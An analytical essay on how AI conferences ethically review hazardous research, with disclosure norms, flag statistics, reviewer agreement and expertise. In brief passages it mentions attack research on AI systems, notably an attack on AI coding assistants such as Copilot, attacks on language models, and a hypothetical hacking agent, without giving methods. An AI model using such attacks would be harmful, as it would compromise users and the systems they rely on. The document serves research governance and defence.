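*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws lessons for AI from computer security. "Security by obscurity" means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make attacks harder, but warn that relying on secrecy gives designers a false sense of security. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Security researchers now routinely publish their designs and invite others to break them.

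Supporters of publishing attack papers argue that the flaws these papers describe already exist, and that a malicious person may find them even if the researchers stay silent. They also argue that publication pushes the owner to repair the system and teaches other designers what to avoid.

Hall and colleagues illustrate this with the history of anonymized data. Organizations used to post census records and film-viewing histories online after removing people's names. Experts had long doubted that this protected anyone, but organizations took the risk more seriously only after researchers showed they could identify individuals in the data. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person. The case suggests that a working demonstration can persuade organizations when a general warning cannot, and a conference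 would lose that benefit if it allowed authors to describe risks only in general terms.

Security researchers do, however, generally expect coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw warns those who can fix it before publishing the details. They also want an attack paper to offer some insight or remedy beyond the attack itself. A reviewer who followed these customs would ask the authors whom they had warned and what defenses they proposed, but would not ask them to suppress the result.

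Hall and colleagues also report that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the testing that uncovers flaws, and that some researchers have had to redact their findings. If conferences routinely rejected attack papers, companies could more easily keep such flaws quiet.

### Flaws that are hard to fix

The argument for openness is strongest when someone can repair the flaw a paper reveals. A software company can often write a patch and send it to its users, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that their field works the same way. Fixing a weakness in a mechanical lock requires replacing the lock. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen can take far longer than publishing a paper about the pathogen, and there may be no good defense against a nuclear weapon. Some misuse of AI, such as fake voices or mass-produced propaganda, exploits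 weaknesses in human judgment, which a software patch can't fix.

Hall and colleagues acknowledge several differences between AI and ordinary software. If a model has memorized private data, it is unclear whether a researcher should notify the model's developer, the data's owner or the people it describes. They also mention a proposal to compare AI with biosecurity instead of computer security, because vulnerabilities in both AI and biology are hard to fix. Some people fear that the spread of AI tools could threaten humanity's survival, and Hall and colleagues say this fear has no counterpart in computer security.

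The same paper can contain both kinds of flaw. *XOXO* (2025) describes an attack on AI coding assistants. The researchers reported it to GitHub before publication, and their later tests suggested that GitHub had fixed the specific problem in its Copilot assistant. But they found the weakness, which they call "an architectural limitation", in several leading models and widely used assistants, so a fix to one product does not remove it from the others.

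The paper on the hypothetical hacking agent from the previous section can be divided in the same way. Maintainers can patch the two previously unknown flaws, and a skilled criminal could measure the agent's success rate without the paper, so neither finding helps attackers much. The code is more dangerous because less skilled attackers could use it against more software than maintainers can patch at once. A reviewer can therefore do more good by asking the authors to restrict access to the code than by rejecting the whole paper.

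### Late review and other ways to publish

Even a reviewer who correctly weighs a paper's benefits against its risks may be too late to change them. Unlike the funding bodies that Prunkl and colleagues also examine, a conference receives research only after it is finished, when the authors have a strong interest in publishing it.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) says that researchers should consider misuse when they choose a project, but that harms are often clearer once a working system exists. This is especially true of dangerous capabilities, because nobody knows how well an AI agent can hack until someone tests it. Peer review can therefore catch risks that earlier review, such as at the funding stage, would miss, but it comes too late to stop researchers from building the system.

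Once authors have posted their full method online as a preprint, a conference's decision no longer determines whether attackers can read it. Hecht and colleagues recognized that preprints escape peer review and asked technology journalists to question researchers about the downsides of their work. Some members of the group wanted journalists to avoid covering preprints at all. This can reduce a paper's publicity, but a determined attacker can still find it. The conference keeps some influence over code and data that the authors have not yet released.

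Authors can also take a rejected paper to another conference. Suppose each venue independently has a 50% chance of rejecting a certain paper on ethical grounds and would otherwise accept it. Authors willing to try three venues would have an 87.5% chance of publishing it. Kaffee and colleagues cite a similar argument by Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, who think a ban on a line of research cannot be enforced internationally and would rather outlaw misuse of the research.

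For these reasons, rejection punishes authors more effectively than it stops attackers. Review could still influence which projects researchers choose, as Hecht and colleagues hoped, but the threat of rejection is weak because conferences so rarely carry it out.

### Education and norms

The organizers of ethics review have mostly defended it on grounds other than limiting hazardous research. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and said they wanted to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. Luccioni and colleagues described the 2022 process in much the same way.

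This defense largely answers the objection about preprints, because an author who learns something from an ethics review may handle the next paper better even if the current one is already online. But education cannot undo the release of a dangerous method, so it is better suited to hazards that build up over many papers than to those where a single paper could cause a disaster. The defense also depends on whether authors change their work in response to review.

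A conference might also influence researchers whose papers never receive an ethics review. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, hope that review will help create a culture of shared responsibility. They suggest that venues start with voluntary requirements, so that researchers can get used to the process and have less reason to game it. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model for setting norms. Scientists there discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The comparison is imperfect because the Asilomar scientists were setting safety rules for future experiments, while conference reviewers see experiments that have already been done.

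Kaffee and colleagues studied how language researchers handle misuse. They define dual use more narrowly than most, as the malicious reuse of work that its creators developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes accidental harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and work whose main purpose is harmful. It would include an attack developed to improve security if criminals later used it.

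An online survey of researchers ran from April to June 2022, and 48 of its 256 participants completed it. Of those who did, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they received from their institutions. Respondents mostly considered misuse while planning and writing, and less after submitting a paper, which is when ethics review takes place.

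The sample was small and mostly from Europe and North America. People interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, although one respondent wrote, "Please don't ruin science." The figures may therefore overstate how much attention the field as a whole gives to the problem. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write an eight-question checklist, which they want conferences to add to their existing checklists. The first question is whether the authors have stated the intended use of their work. The next four cover whether others could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress social groups, or to manipulate people. The last three cover prevention: whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them in the subject, and whether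 its ethics board reviewed and approved the work for dual use.

The checklist names particular misuses, which makes it harder for authors to answer with a vague sentence about society. But it has gaps for hazardous papers. It has no separate question about crime, which survey respondents mentioned as a possible harm, because Kaffee and colleagues thought the subject too broad and believed the other questions could cover it. Researchers submitting a paper on a hacking agent would have to fit criminal break-ins under military use or harm to groups in society. The checklist also has no question about whether the authors have warned the owner of a vulnerable system or whether a fix exists.

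## What the conferences' own records show

Organizers can reject a hazardous paper or attach conditions to its acceptance, but they seldom report how often they do either. The table lists the available figures for NeurIPS and ICLR. All the flag counts come from the organizers except the one for ICLR 2026, which comes from outside researchers. A dash marks a figure the organizers have not reported.

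| Venue and year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Conditional acceptances | Ethical rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – (13 reviewed) | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | – | 10 | – | 1, in part |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 447 | 81 or 112 | Up to 4 recommended | Up to 4 recommended |
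| NeurIPS 2023, main track | 12,345 | 395 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2023, datasets track | 976 | 107 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2024, both tracks | 17,491 | 958 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025, both tracks | 23,570 | – | – | – |
| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 190 | 5 | None reported |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | – | – |

### Outcomes at NeurIPS

According to the chairs' report in Computational Complexity, a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS pilot. NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, and the chairs did not say what happened to the other two. Four in 13 is the rejection rate only for flagged papers with strong technical reviews, because the others were not sent to the ethics reviewers. Most of the 13 would therefore probably have been accepted without the ethical concern. Nobody has published the number of flagged papers that the ethics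 reviewers did not see.

The 2021 ethics reviews also covered papers that were going to be rejected on technical grounds. Bengio and colleagues report 265 flagged papers, or 2.9% of main-track submissions, though they give 264 elsewhere in the same post. Ethics reviewers assessed 250 of them, leaving about 14 without an ethics review. The organizers attached conditions to eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one other paper.

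The NeurIPS organizers seem to have become more lenient between 2020 and 2021, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. The conference penalized 11 papers out of 13 in 2020 and nine out of 250 in 2021. Much of that change comes from the larger pool. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers in 2021, or about 42, and roughly one in five of those had to meet an ethical condition first. In 2020 the share was at least seven out of nine.

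The datasets track, which reviews datasets and benchmarks, joined the 2021 process late. Reviewers flagged 10 of its papers, and the track rejected one partly for ethical reasons. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the track's papers. They judged two of the issues minor, 25 serious and four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track chairs made the final decisions, but the post does not include them. There is no similar breakdown for the main track.

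NeurIPS appears to have published no outcomes for later years, and none of its accounts describes the rejected papers. As Computational Complexity remarked about the four rejections in 2020, an outsider cannot tell what criteria the organizers used. One of the rejected papers may have described a dangerous attack, but nothing in the public record indicates that.

### Two counts for 2022

The 2022 and 2023 NeurIPS ethics review chairs give different counts of the papers reviewers flagged in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the process that year, count 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, for a total of 500. The 2023 chairs count 362 and 112, for a total of 474 (NeurIPS, 2023). They label their table "preliminary" and do not mention the earlier figures.

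The datasets figure of 112 may be due to double counting, since it equals the 81 flagged papers plus the 31 in which the chairs confirmed a problem. The match could also be a coincidence, and no similar sum explains the main-track figure.

The 2023 chairs were "heartened" that reviewers had flagged fewer papers in the datasets track even though submissions had more than doubled. By their count, flagged papers fell from 112 in 2022 to 107 in 2023, but the 2022 chairs had counted only 81, which would make the 2023 figure an increase. The share of papers flagged fell to 11.0%, from 25.1% using the 2023 chairs' count for 2022 or 18.1% using the 2022 chairs' count. The 2023 chairs took the decline as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers may simply have become more selective. The 2022 chairs had found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of their 81 flagged datasets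 papers.

### Flags are rising faster than submissions

In 2024, reviewers flagged 958 papers across the two tracks, according to NeurIPS (2024). That was 91% more than in 2023, while submissions grew by 31%. The flag rate rose from 3.8% to 5.5%, reversing the previous year's decline, which had pleased the chairs. NeurIPS published the total in a press fact sheet, without categories, outcomes or an explanation of the increase.

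The next year's fact sheet, from NeurIPS (2025), lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377, but doesn't give the number of flagged papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers the main track's 21,575 submissions at length, and NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) does the same for another 1,995, but neither includes any ethics figures. No count of flagged papers for 2026 appears to be public either.

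ICML seems never to have published one. It must have the data, since its review form records the flags. Its 2026 totals would be somewhat easier to interpret than those from NeurIPS's early years, because ICML sends flags for plagiarism and other integrity problems straight to the program chairs.

ICLR is easier to study because it makes its reviews public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched those reviews for ticked ethics boxes and found 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The conference also grew over this period. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, an unofficial compilation, lists 4,955 submissions for 2023, and ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026.

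The organizers counted 190 flagged papers in 2023, which gives a flag rate of 3.8%, compared with 5.6% in 2026. At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 750 papers in 2026 instead of 1,100, so growth in submissions explains most of the 2026 total but not the remaining 350 or so. The comparison is rough because the organizers and the researchers may have counted flags differently.

More hazardous research could account for some of the extra flags, but other explanations are possible. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models, treated violations as breaches of its code of ethics, and rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications. A reviewer who suspected undisclosed use or a fake citation had a reason to flag a paper for ethics review, whatever its topic.

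A conference can also have a high flag rate when hardly any of its papers are hazardous. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had nearly the same rate as ICLR 2026. According to FAccT (2025), reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 of 812 submissions, most often because a study with human subjects did not mention review by an ethics board.

### How ICLR sorted its flags in 2023

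ICLR published an unusually full account of how it handled the 190 papers flagged in 2023. The five program chairs went through all of them and decided which needed to go to the separate ethics committee.

They sorted the papers by type of concern. The program chairs handled plagiarism. Papers whose authors had no right to use their data went to senior organizers and ICLR's lawyers. The committee took papers containing possibly offensive language and any concern that was "tricky to conclude", but it took studies of human subjects only if there were obvious risks.

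These rules do not mention attacks, weapons or deliberate misuse. A paper on a dangerous capability could have reached the committee as a tricky case. But the chairs could also have treated it like any other language model paper, and the committee saw those only if the model was in use or could cause immediate harm. That test suits a biased hiring model, which harms people only once an employer adopts it, but works badly for an attack method, which readers can use as soon as the paper is public.

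The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. ICLR accepted five of them on condition that the authors address the committee's concerns. ICLR says it either accepted the other papers after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so it apparently rejected none on ethical grounds.

To save effort, ICLR gave priority in ethics review to flagged papers with an average technical score above 4.5 out of 10. It reviewed a lower-scoring paper only if the chairs were considering accepting it. This ensured that no flagged paper entered the program unexamined, but researchers whose papers scored lower may have received no ethical advice. Their papers still became public, and an attack may work just as well when the paper describing it is badly written.

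### What the categories reveal about hazardous papers

NeurIPS has published flags by category for three years, for the main track only. The 2023 chairs' percentages are wrong, apparently because they divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total of 362 instead of the 2023 total of 395. The last column of the table corrects this. Because a reviewer could tick several categories, the shares do not add up to 100%.

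| Category | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 share, as published | 2023 share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 | 33.7% | 30.9% |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
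| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 | 10.8% | 9.9% |

A hazardous paper would most naturally fall under "inappropriate potential applications and impact", where flags rose from 47 in 2022 to 76 in 2023. A change to the form can explain this increase, so it may not reflect growing concern about misuse. In 2022, reviewers flagged 80 papers without naming a category and answered "I don't know" for another 38. In 2023, they had to choose at least one category, so nearly every count went up.

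If those 118 papers had no other category ticked, 244 papers in 2022 had a specific category, and 19.3% of them were flagged for inappropriate applications. The share was 19.6% in 2021, and the corrected share for 2023 was 19.2%. About a fifth of flags concerned inappropriate applications in all three years, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

Only some of these papers can have revealed an attack or a dangerous capability. The form gave human rights concerns as its example, and Bengio and colleagues list facial recognition, police profiling and tools for producing fake faces and voices among the common issues of 2021. A hacking paper could fall under "privacy and security", but the 2021 form's example was consent, so many of these flags probably concerned personal data.

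The two categories together had 167 flags in 2023. Even if each flag had been for a different hazardous paper, those papers would have made up only 1.4% of main-track submissions.

The breakdown also leaves out the datasets track, where researchers who build tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to submit. In 2023, the flag rate there was more than three times the main track's. Luccioni and colleagues mention consent, privacy, biometrics and the collection of data from websites in their account of the track's 2022 flags. They refer to the "risk of harm" from datasets without specifying the harm.

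Flags also miss papers that no technical reviewer thought to question. The NeurIPS organizers looked for some of these in 2021 and 2022 by searching submissions for keywords. The terms they report concern withdrawn datasets, surveillance, facial recognition and the generation of biometric data, and none concern hacking, weapons or attacks on AI systems. Such a search adds papers of the kinds the organizers already worry about, which makes hazardous papers look rarer by comparison.

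#### Attack papers

The clearest sign of attack papers in the 2021 record is the problem of undisclosed vulnerabilities in deployed systems, but Bengio and colleagues do not say how many papers it affected.

ICLR's *Code of Ethics Cases* (2024) describes plagiarism, simultaneous submission to two venues and evidence of collusion, but not hazardous research. The organizers discussed hazards at the 2025 town hall, an open meeting at the conference. According to CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), an account on an unofficial discussion site, reviewers raised concerns such as "attack methods without mitigation" and "potential for misuse", and many flags gave no details. When the organizers grouped the concerns more carefully, the legality of data was the most common, with 38 cases, followed by harm from misuse and by privacy. Some flags had no real basis.

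"Attack methods without mitigation" is the only category in any of these records that is specific to attack papers. The wording suggests that reviewers objected more to the lack of a defense than to the attack itself, and authors can often add a defense. CSPaper does not give the number of cases in this category. If data legality was the largest group, there were at most 38 misuse cases, or about 0.3% of the 11,603 submissions reported by ICLR (2025). The official source for the meeting is a video, and the page that lists it, *2025 Town Hall* (Yue, 2025), has no written figures, so the categories come only from CSPaper's account.

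The most specific official statement about attacks comes from computational linguistics. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs name attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes in the papers they reviewed. They recommend coordinated vulnerability disclosure and advise researchers to seek legal guidance before starting. They too do not say how many papers were about attacks. Reviewers flagged 391 papers in all, and the chairs decided that 75 needed a full ethics review.

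No venue publishes a count of papers flagged for dangerous capabilities, and the organizers' figures do not show whether any venue has ever rejected a paper for that reason. An outsider could count the flags at ICLR by reading its public reviews, but only the organizers could count them at NeurIPS and ICML.

### Why flagged papers do worse

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, it would have accepted about 68 flagged papers instead of 42. Bengio and colleagues point out that the real gap is probably wider, because the overall rate includes papers that were never reviewed.

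The organizers rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, so the shortfall of about 25 is not good evidence that flags cause rejection. Many flagged papers were probably weak already, including those that reviewers flagged for poor presentation. Another 47 flags were for research integrity, and a committee would reject a plagiarized paper even if no one had flagged it.

Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. The flag may have prompted some withdrawals, but authors learned of it during the initial response period, when they were also answering technical reviews and had not yet received ethics reviews. Those with poor scores had good reason to withdraw anyway. Withdrawals do not explain the whole gap in acceptance rates, because NeurIPS accepted about 23% of the flagged papers that remained, compared with 32% of all remaining submissions.

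A flag could still do harm indirectly, for instance by making other reviewers suspicious enough to lower their scores. The organizers could test this by comparing flagged papers with unflagged ones that had the same initial scores. NeurIPS could have run a better test in 2021, when it sent several hundred papers to two independent committees as an experiment. In some cases only one committee flagged the paper, so the organizers could have checked whether that committee was also more likely to reject it. Bengio and colleagues do not report this comparison.

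The gap in acceptance rates seems to be smaller at ICLR. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 papers flagged there between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Most of the remaining 26% or so were presumably accepted. The acceptance rate for all submissions was 32% in 2023 and, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, between 27% and 32% in the next three years. The figures for flagged papers cover every kind of flag, and hazardous papers may fare quite differently. For example, whatever makes a new attack on a popular chatbot worrying to technical reviewers could also impress them.

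ACL's 2024 figures separate papers by the seriousness of their ethical issues. Authors first receive reviews through ACL Rolling Review and then choose whether to submit the paper to the conference. Of 24 papers with minor issues, authors submitted 19, and ACL accepted 12. Of 26 with serious issues, authors submitted seven, and ACL accepted three. ACL's ethics chairs had recommended rejecting four other papers. Authors submitted one, and ACL rejected it.

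These numbers are small, but authors withdrew most papers with serious problems before the conference had to decide on them. Some may have withdrawn because of the ethics review, and others because they got bad technical reviews or preferred another venue.

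## Whether reviewers agree and have the right expertise

Whether a hazardous paper gets an ethics review depends partly on which technical reviewers happen to read it first, since one group might flag it and another might let it through. NeurIPS has data on how much the choice of reviewers matters, but only for ethics concerns in general.

### Two committees flagged different papers

In 2021, NeurIPS ran an experiment to find out how random its decisions were. It sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of these papers. Bengio and colleagues report that, among the same 882 papers, the original committee raised ethics flags on 23 and the duplicate committee on 22. Only three papers received flags from both.

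If both sets of committees had flagged papers at random, they would have shared 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers on average, and three or more only about 2% of the time. The committees were therefore probably reacting to something real in the papers. Even so, when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of this kind of agreement. It equals 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The correction for chance matters here because most papers raise no ethical concern. The committees made the same choice on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, but committees flagging at random at the same rates would have matched on 95.0%. Kappa compares the actual improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

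κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

This estimate is rough because it rests on three papers. One shared paper more or fewer would have changed kappa to 0.16 or 0.07.

The committees agreed much more about acceptance, which machine learning researchers already consider fairly random. The 2023 paper estimates that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if NeurIPS ran the review process again. Together with the 23% disagreement, this implies that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%, so kappa for acceptance is about 0.35.

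Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. Bengio and colleagues found that 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer, and that only eight papers at the conference had flags from more than one. Nishi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 25 review histories from ICLR, where usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. A lone flag doesn't prove disagreement, because the other reviewers may assume that one flag is enough. The duplicate committees are better evidence of disagreement because they worked independently.

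These figures don't separate hazardous papers from the rest. About a fifth of the papers flagged in 2021 had a flag for inappropriate applications, so perhaps nine of the 45 flags in the experiment were of that kind, too few to measure agreement. Reviewers may agree more about an obvious hazard, such as a program that breaks into computers, than about a missing consent form, or they may agree less because they have to guess how other people would use the paper.

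### Ethics reviewers agreed more often

The ethics reviewers had an easier task, because someone had already picked out the papers. Each could tick a box if a paper had no ethical issue. Of the 202 papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer ticked it for 61%. For 42% of those papers, the other reviewer did see an issue.

Of the 202 papers, the pairs split on about 26%, agreed that there was no issue on about 35%, and both left the box empty on the other 39%. If an empty box means that the reviewer saw an issue, the pairs agreed on about 74% of papers. On that assumption, ethics reviewers found an issue about half the time, so chance would produce 50% agreement and kappa is about 0.49. The true figure would be different if some ethics reviewers left the box empty because they were unsure.

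The ethics reviewers agreed less about whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of papers, at least one ethics reviewer indicated that the authors had not, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought they had acknowledged it adequately. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.23. This is often the more important judgment for hazardous papers, because people can see without expert help that a hacking agent could be misused, but ethics reviewers have to decide whether the authors have dealt with the risk.

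| Decision at NeurIPS 2021 | Papers | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 882 | 77% | 65% | 0.35 |
| Flag for ethics review | 882 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 0.11 |
| Does a flagged paper have an ethical issue? | 202 | 74% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Have the authors acknowledged it? | 202 | 65% | 54% | 0.23 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Both ethics reviewers saw no issue in 35% of papers, yet only 18% of papers drew no complaint that the authors had failed to acknowledge an issue. For at least 17% of papers, then, both reviewers apparently found no issue, but at least one of them still faulted the authors for not acknowledging one. Some reviewers must have understood the boxes differently.

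Choosing which papers to flag was nevertheless far less consistent (kappa of 0.11) than judging the flagged ones (0.49). Kappa tends to be lower for rare events, which explains part of the gap, but an overlap of three papers out of 42 is still small. NeurIPS could therefore gain more from better flagging than from better ethics reviews, because a second ethics reviewer may correct the first, but neither sees a paper that wasn't flagged.

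### False alarms

Bengio and colleagues call a flag a false positive if the ethics reviewers find no issue of concern in the paper. By that definition, about 35% of flagged papers in 2021 were false positives, because neither ethics reviewer saw an issue in them. Some of these flags came from technical reviewers who simply disliked the paper, but dislike cannot explain them all. In at least one of the ICLR cases that Nishi and colleagues read, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a higher score than the other reviewers did.

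Other reviewers flagged papers without naming a category of concern, as happened with 115 of the 419 papers flagged in the NeurIPS main track in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues had to check all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Participants also complained that technical reviewers could not explain a concern beyond choosing a category, so ethics reviewers sometimes struggled to identify the problem.

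Some reviewers at NAACL (2021), the North American computational linguistics conference, also flagged papers without explaining why. Reviewers flagged 156 papers in total, and the two ethics chairs cut the number to 113 before assigning ethics reviewers. Most of the discarded flags had no written justification, and the chairs asked those reviewers to supply one or untick the box. The chairs later made recommendations on 30 papers still in contention for acceptance. They found 11 acceptable as they were and recommended revising or rejecting the other 19, which suggests that flags that survived the check were often worth raising.

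NAACL's technical reviewers flagged 8% of main-track papers, compared with 2.9% at NeurIPS that year. NAACL had given its reviewers a list of ethics questions to consider for each paper, which may have made them more alert, but the two conferences also attract different research.

An unexplained flag on a hazardous paper is almost as bad as no flag. A technical reviewer might sense that a new attack is dangerous but be unable to explain why, and then withdraw the flag when a chair asks for a justification. But if chairs accept every unexplained flag, ethics reviewers spend their limited time on papers that have no ethical problems.

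### Missed papers

Missed papers are harder to count, but the 2021 experiment gives some indication. If a third of the flags were false alarms but all three papers that both committees flagged had real problems, each committee would have caught only about a fifth of the real problems the other found.

NeurIPS ran keyword searches in 2021 and 2022 that found papers with ethical problems no technical reviewer had flagged. The 2021 search came late in the process, and Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs search systematically and earlier, so that such papers would go to ethics review automatically.

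Keyword searches work well for withdrawn datasets because each has a distinctive name, but attack papers are harder to find this way. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied ethics at the four leading computer security conferences, partly by searching published papers for telltale words. They compiled a list of terms for research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but gave up on a list for attack research because the sections with "attack" in their headings were too numerous and varied. At a machine learning conference, searching for "attack" would also bring up many harmless papers about fooling image classifiers.

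A search for names of pathogens or hacking tools would be more precise, but it would miss any hazard that nobody had thought to list. One person interviewed by Hantke and colleagues suggested that ethics committees also review a random sample of unflagged papers. This could show how many ethical problems technical reviewers miss, though the sample would have to be large to include many hazardous papers.

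### Who could judge a hazardous paper?

Two ethics reviewers can agree and both be wrong, especially if neither understands the technology. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, many from outside machine learning. The table lists the number of reviewers in each field and the number of flags in the matching category. Some reviewers are counted more than once because they had more than one field. The last column gives the number of reviewers per flag.

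| Field | Ethics reviewers | Flagged papers | Reviewers per flagged paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 | 2.7 |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 43 | 22 | 2.0 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 47 | 52 | 0.9 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 | 0.7 |
| Research integrity | 24 | 47 | 0.5 |
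| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 | 0.5 |

Almost nine in ten ethics reviewers knew about bias and fairness, but technical reviewers flagged more papers for inappropriate applications, privacy and security, or research integrity than for bias and fairness. The two fields closest to hazardous research had fewer than one ethics reviewer per flagged paper. Each paper needed two ethics reviewers, so those in these fields either took on several papers or left some to colleagues with other expertise.

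Even these numbers probably overstate the expertise available for hazardous papers. The 34 people under "privacy and security" may have included specialists in data protection who had never attacked a computer system. The table has no row for biology, so if a paper described an AI system that designs toxins, the organizers would probably have looked among the 47 people under inappropriate applications. Some of the 105 may well have known about toxins or hacking, but the organizers could not have identified them from these categories.

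The organizers knew that matching papers with ethics reviewers was a problem. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues reported that the categories did not make this easy and suggested adding more. *Request* (2023), a post on a Julia programming language forum, relayed a call from NeurIPS for ethics reviewers, particularly in human rights and inappropriate applications and in security and privacy. NeurIPS was apparently short of reviewers in both of the fields needed to assess a hazardous paper.

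*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reproduces a later NeurIPS form that added a category for breaches of the Code of Ethics, including missing safeguards and missing disclosure. That category fits an attack on a deployed product fairly well, but the form still had no category for cyberattacks or biology. Its examples for "privacy and security" were consent, surveillance and data storage.

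### The dispute over expertise

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* warns that ordinary technical reviewers may lack the qualifications to judge ethics or be unwilling to take the time. One option it describes is a separate committee of experts in fields such as human subjects research, security and philosophy. Only the committee would need thorough training, but the paper accepts that technical reviewers would fail to flag some submissions for it.

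Hantke and colleagues' interviews with 20 security researchers, half of them senior figures such as program chairs, support this worry. Some feared that technically focused reviewers would overlook ethics. One participant said the papers with the most ethical problems were those whose authors had not realized that ethics applied to their work. A technical reviewer from the same field could easily make the same mistake.

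Most participants liked the idea of adding philosophers, sociologists or lawyers to ethics committees, but some worried that differences in terminology and a lack of technical knowledge would keep these outsiders from understanding the research. Nishi and colleagues found that some ICLR authors likewise responded to ethical criticism by blaming it on a misunderstanding of their field. Authors have an obvious interest in saying so, but an ethics reviewer who has never worked in security could fail to tell a routine test from a dangerous new weapon.

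Reviewing a hazardous paper requires both technical and ethical knowledge. For a paper on a hacking agent, reviewers have to judge how much the code would help a criminal who already has other tools, and whether the benefit to defenders justifies that help. Security experts are better placed to answer the first question, but those who publish attacks themselves may be too ready to approve of publishing them. According to two participants, the USENIX Security conference tried to solve this problem in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical members of its ethics committee for joint reviews, and the pairs worked well together.

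Expertise also cannot make up for what authors leave out. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), another interview study, found that reviewers working outside their specialty relied on the authors' explanations. One participant thought a reviewer could not determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors had addressed the issues in writing. Authors who describe a danger may therefore attract more criticism than authors who don't mention it.

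Conferences also cannot rely on reviewers to know when they lack the expertise to review a paper. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in computer science peer review that found no correlation between reviewers' self-rated expertise or confidence and the quality of their reviews. This is a problem for the Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS, where a technical reviewer who wrongly feels able to assess a benchmark for dangerous capabilities does not have to send it to ethics review.

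### Recruitment and workload

In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed. The next year it invited all of them again and added an open call, which brought the total to 396, according to NeurIPS. Another 76 people volunteered for emergency reviews. With two reviews for each of the 502 flagged papers, each of the 396 reviewers would have had about 2.5 papers. In 2024, the conference had 377 ethics reviewers for 958 flagged papers, which would be about five each at two reviews per paper.

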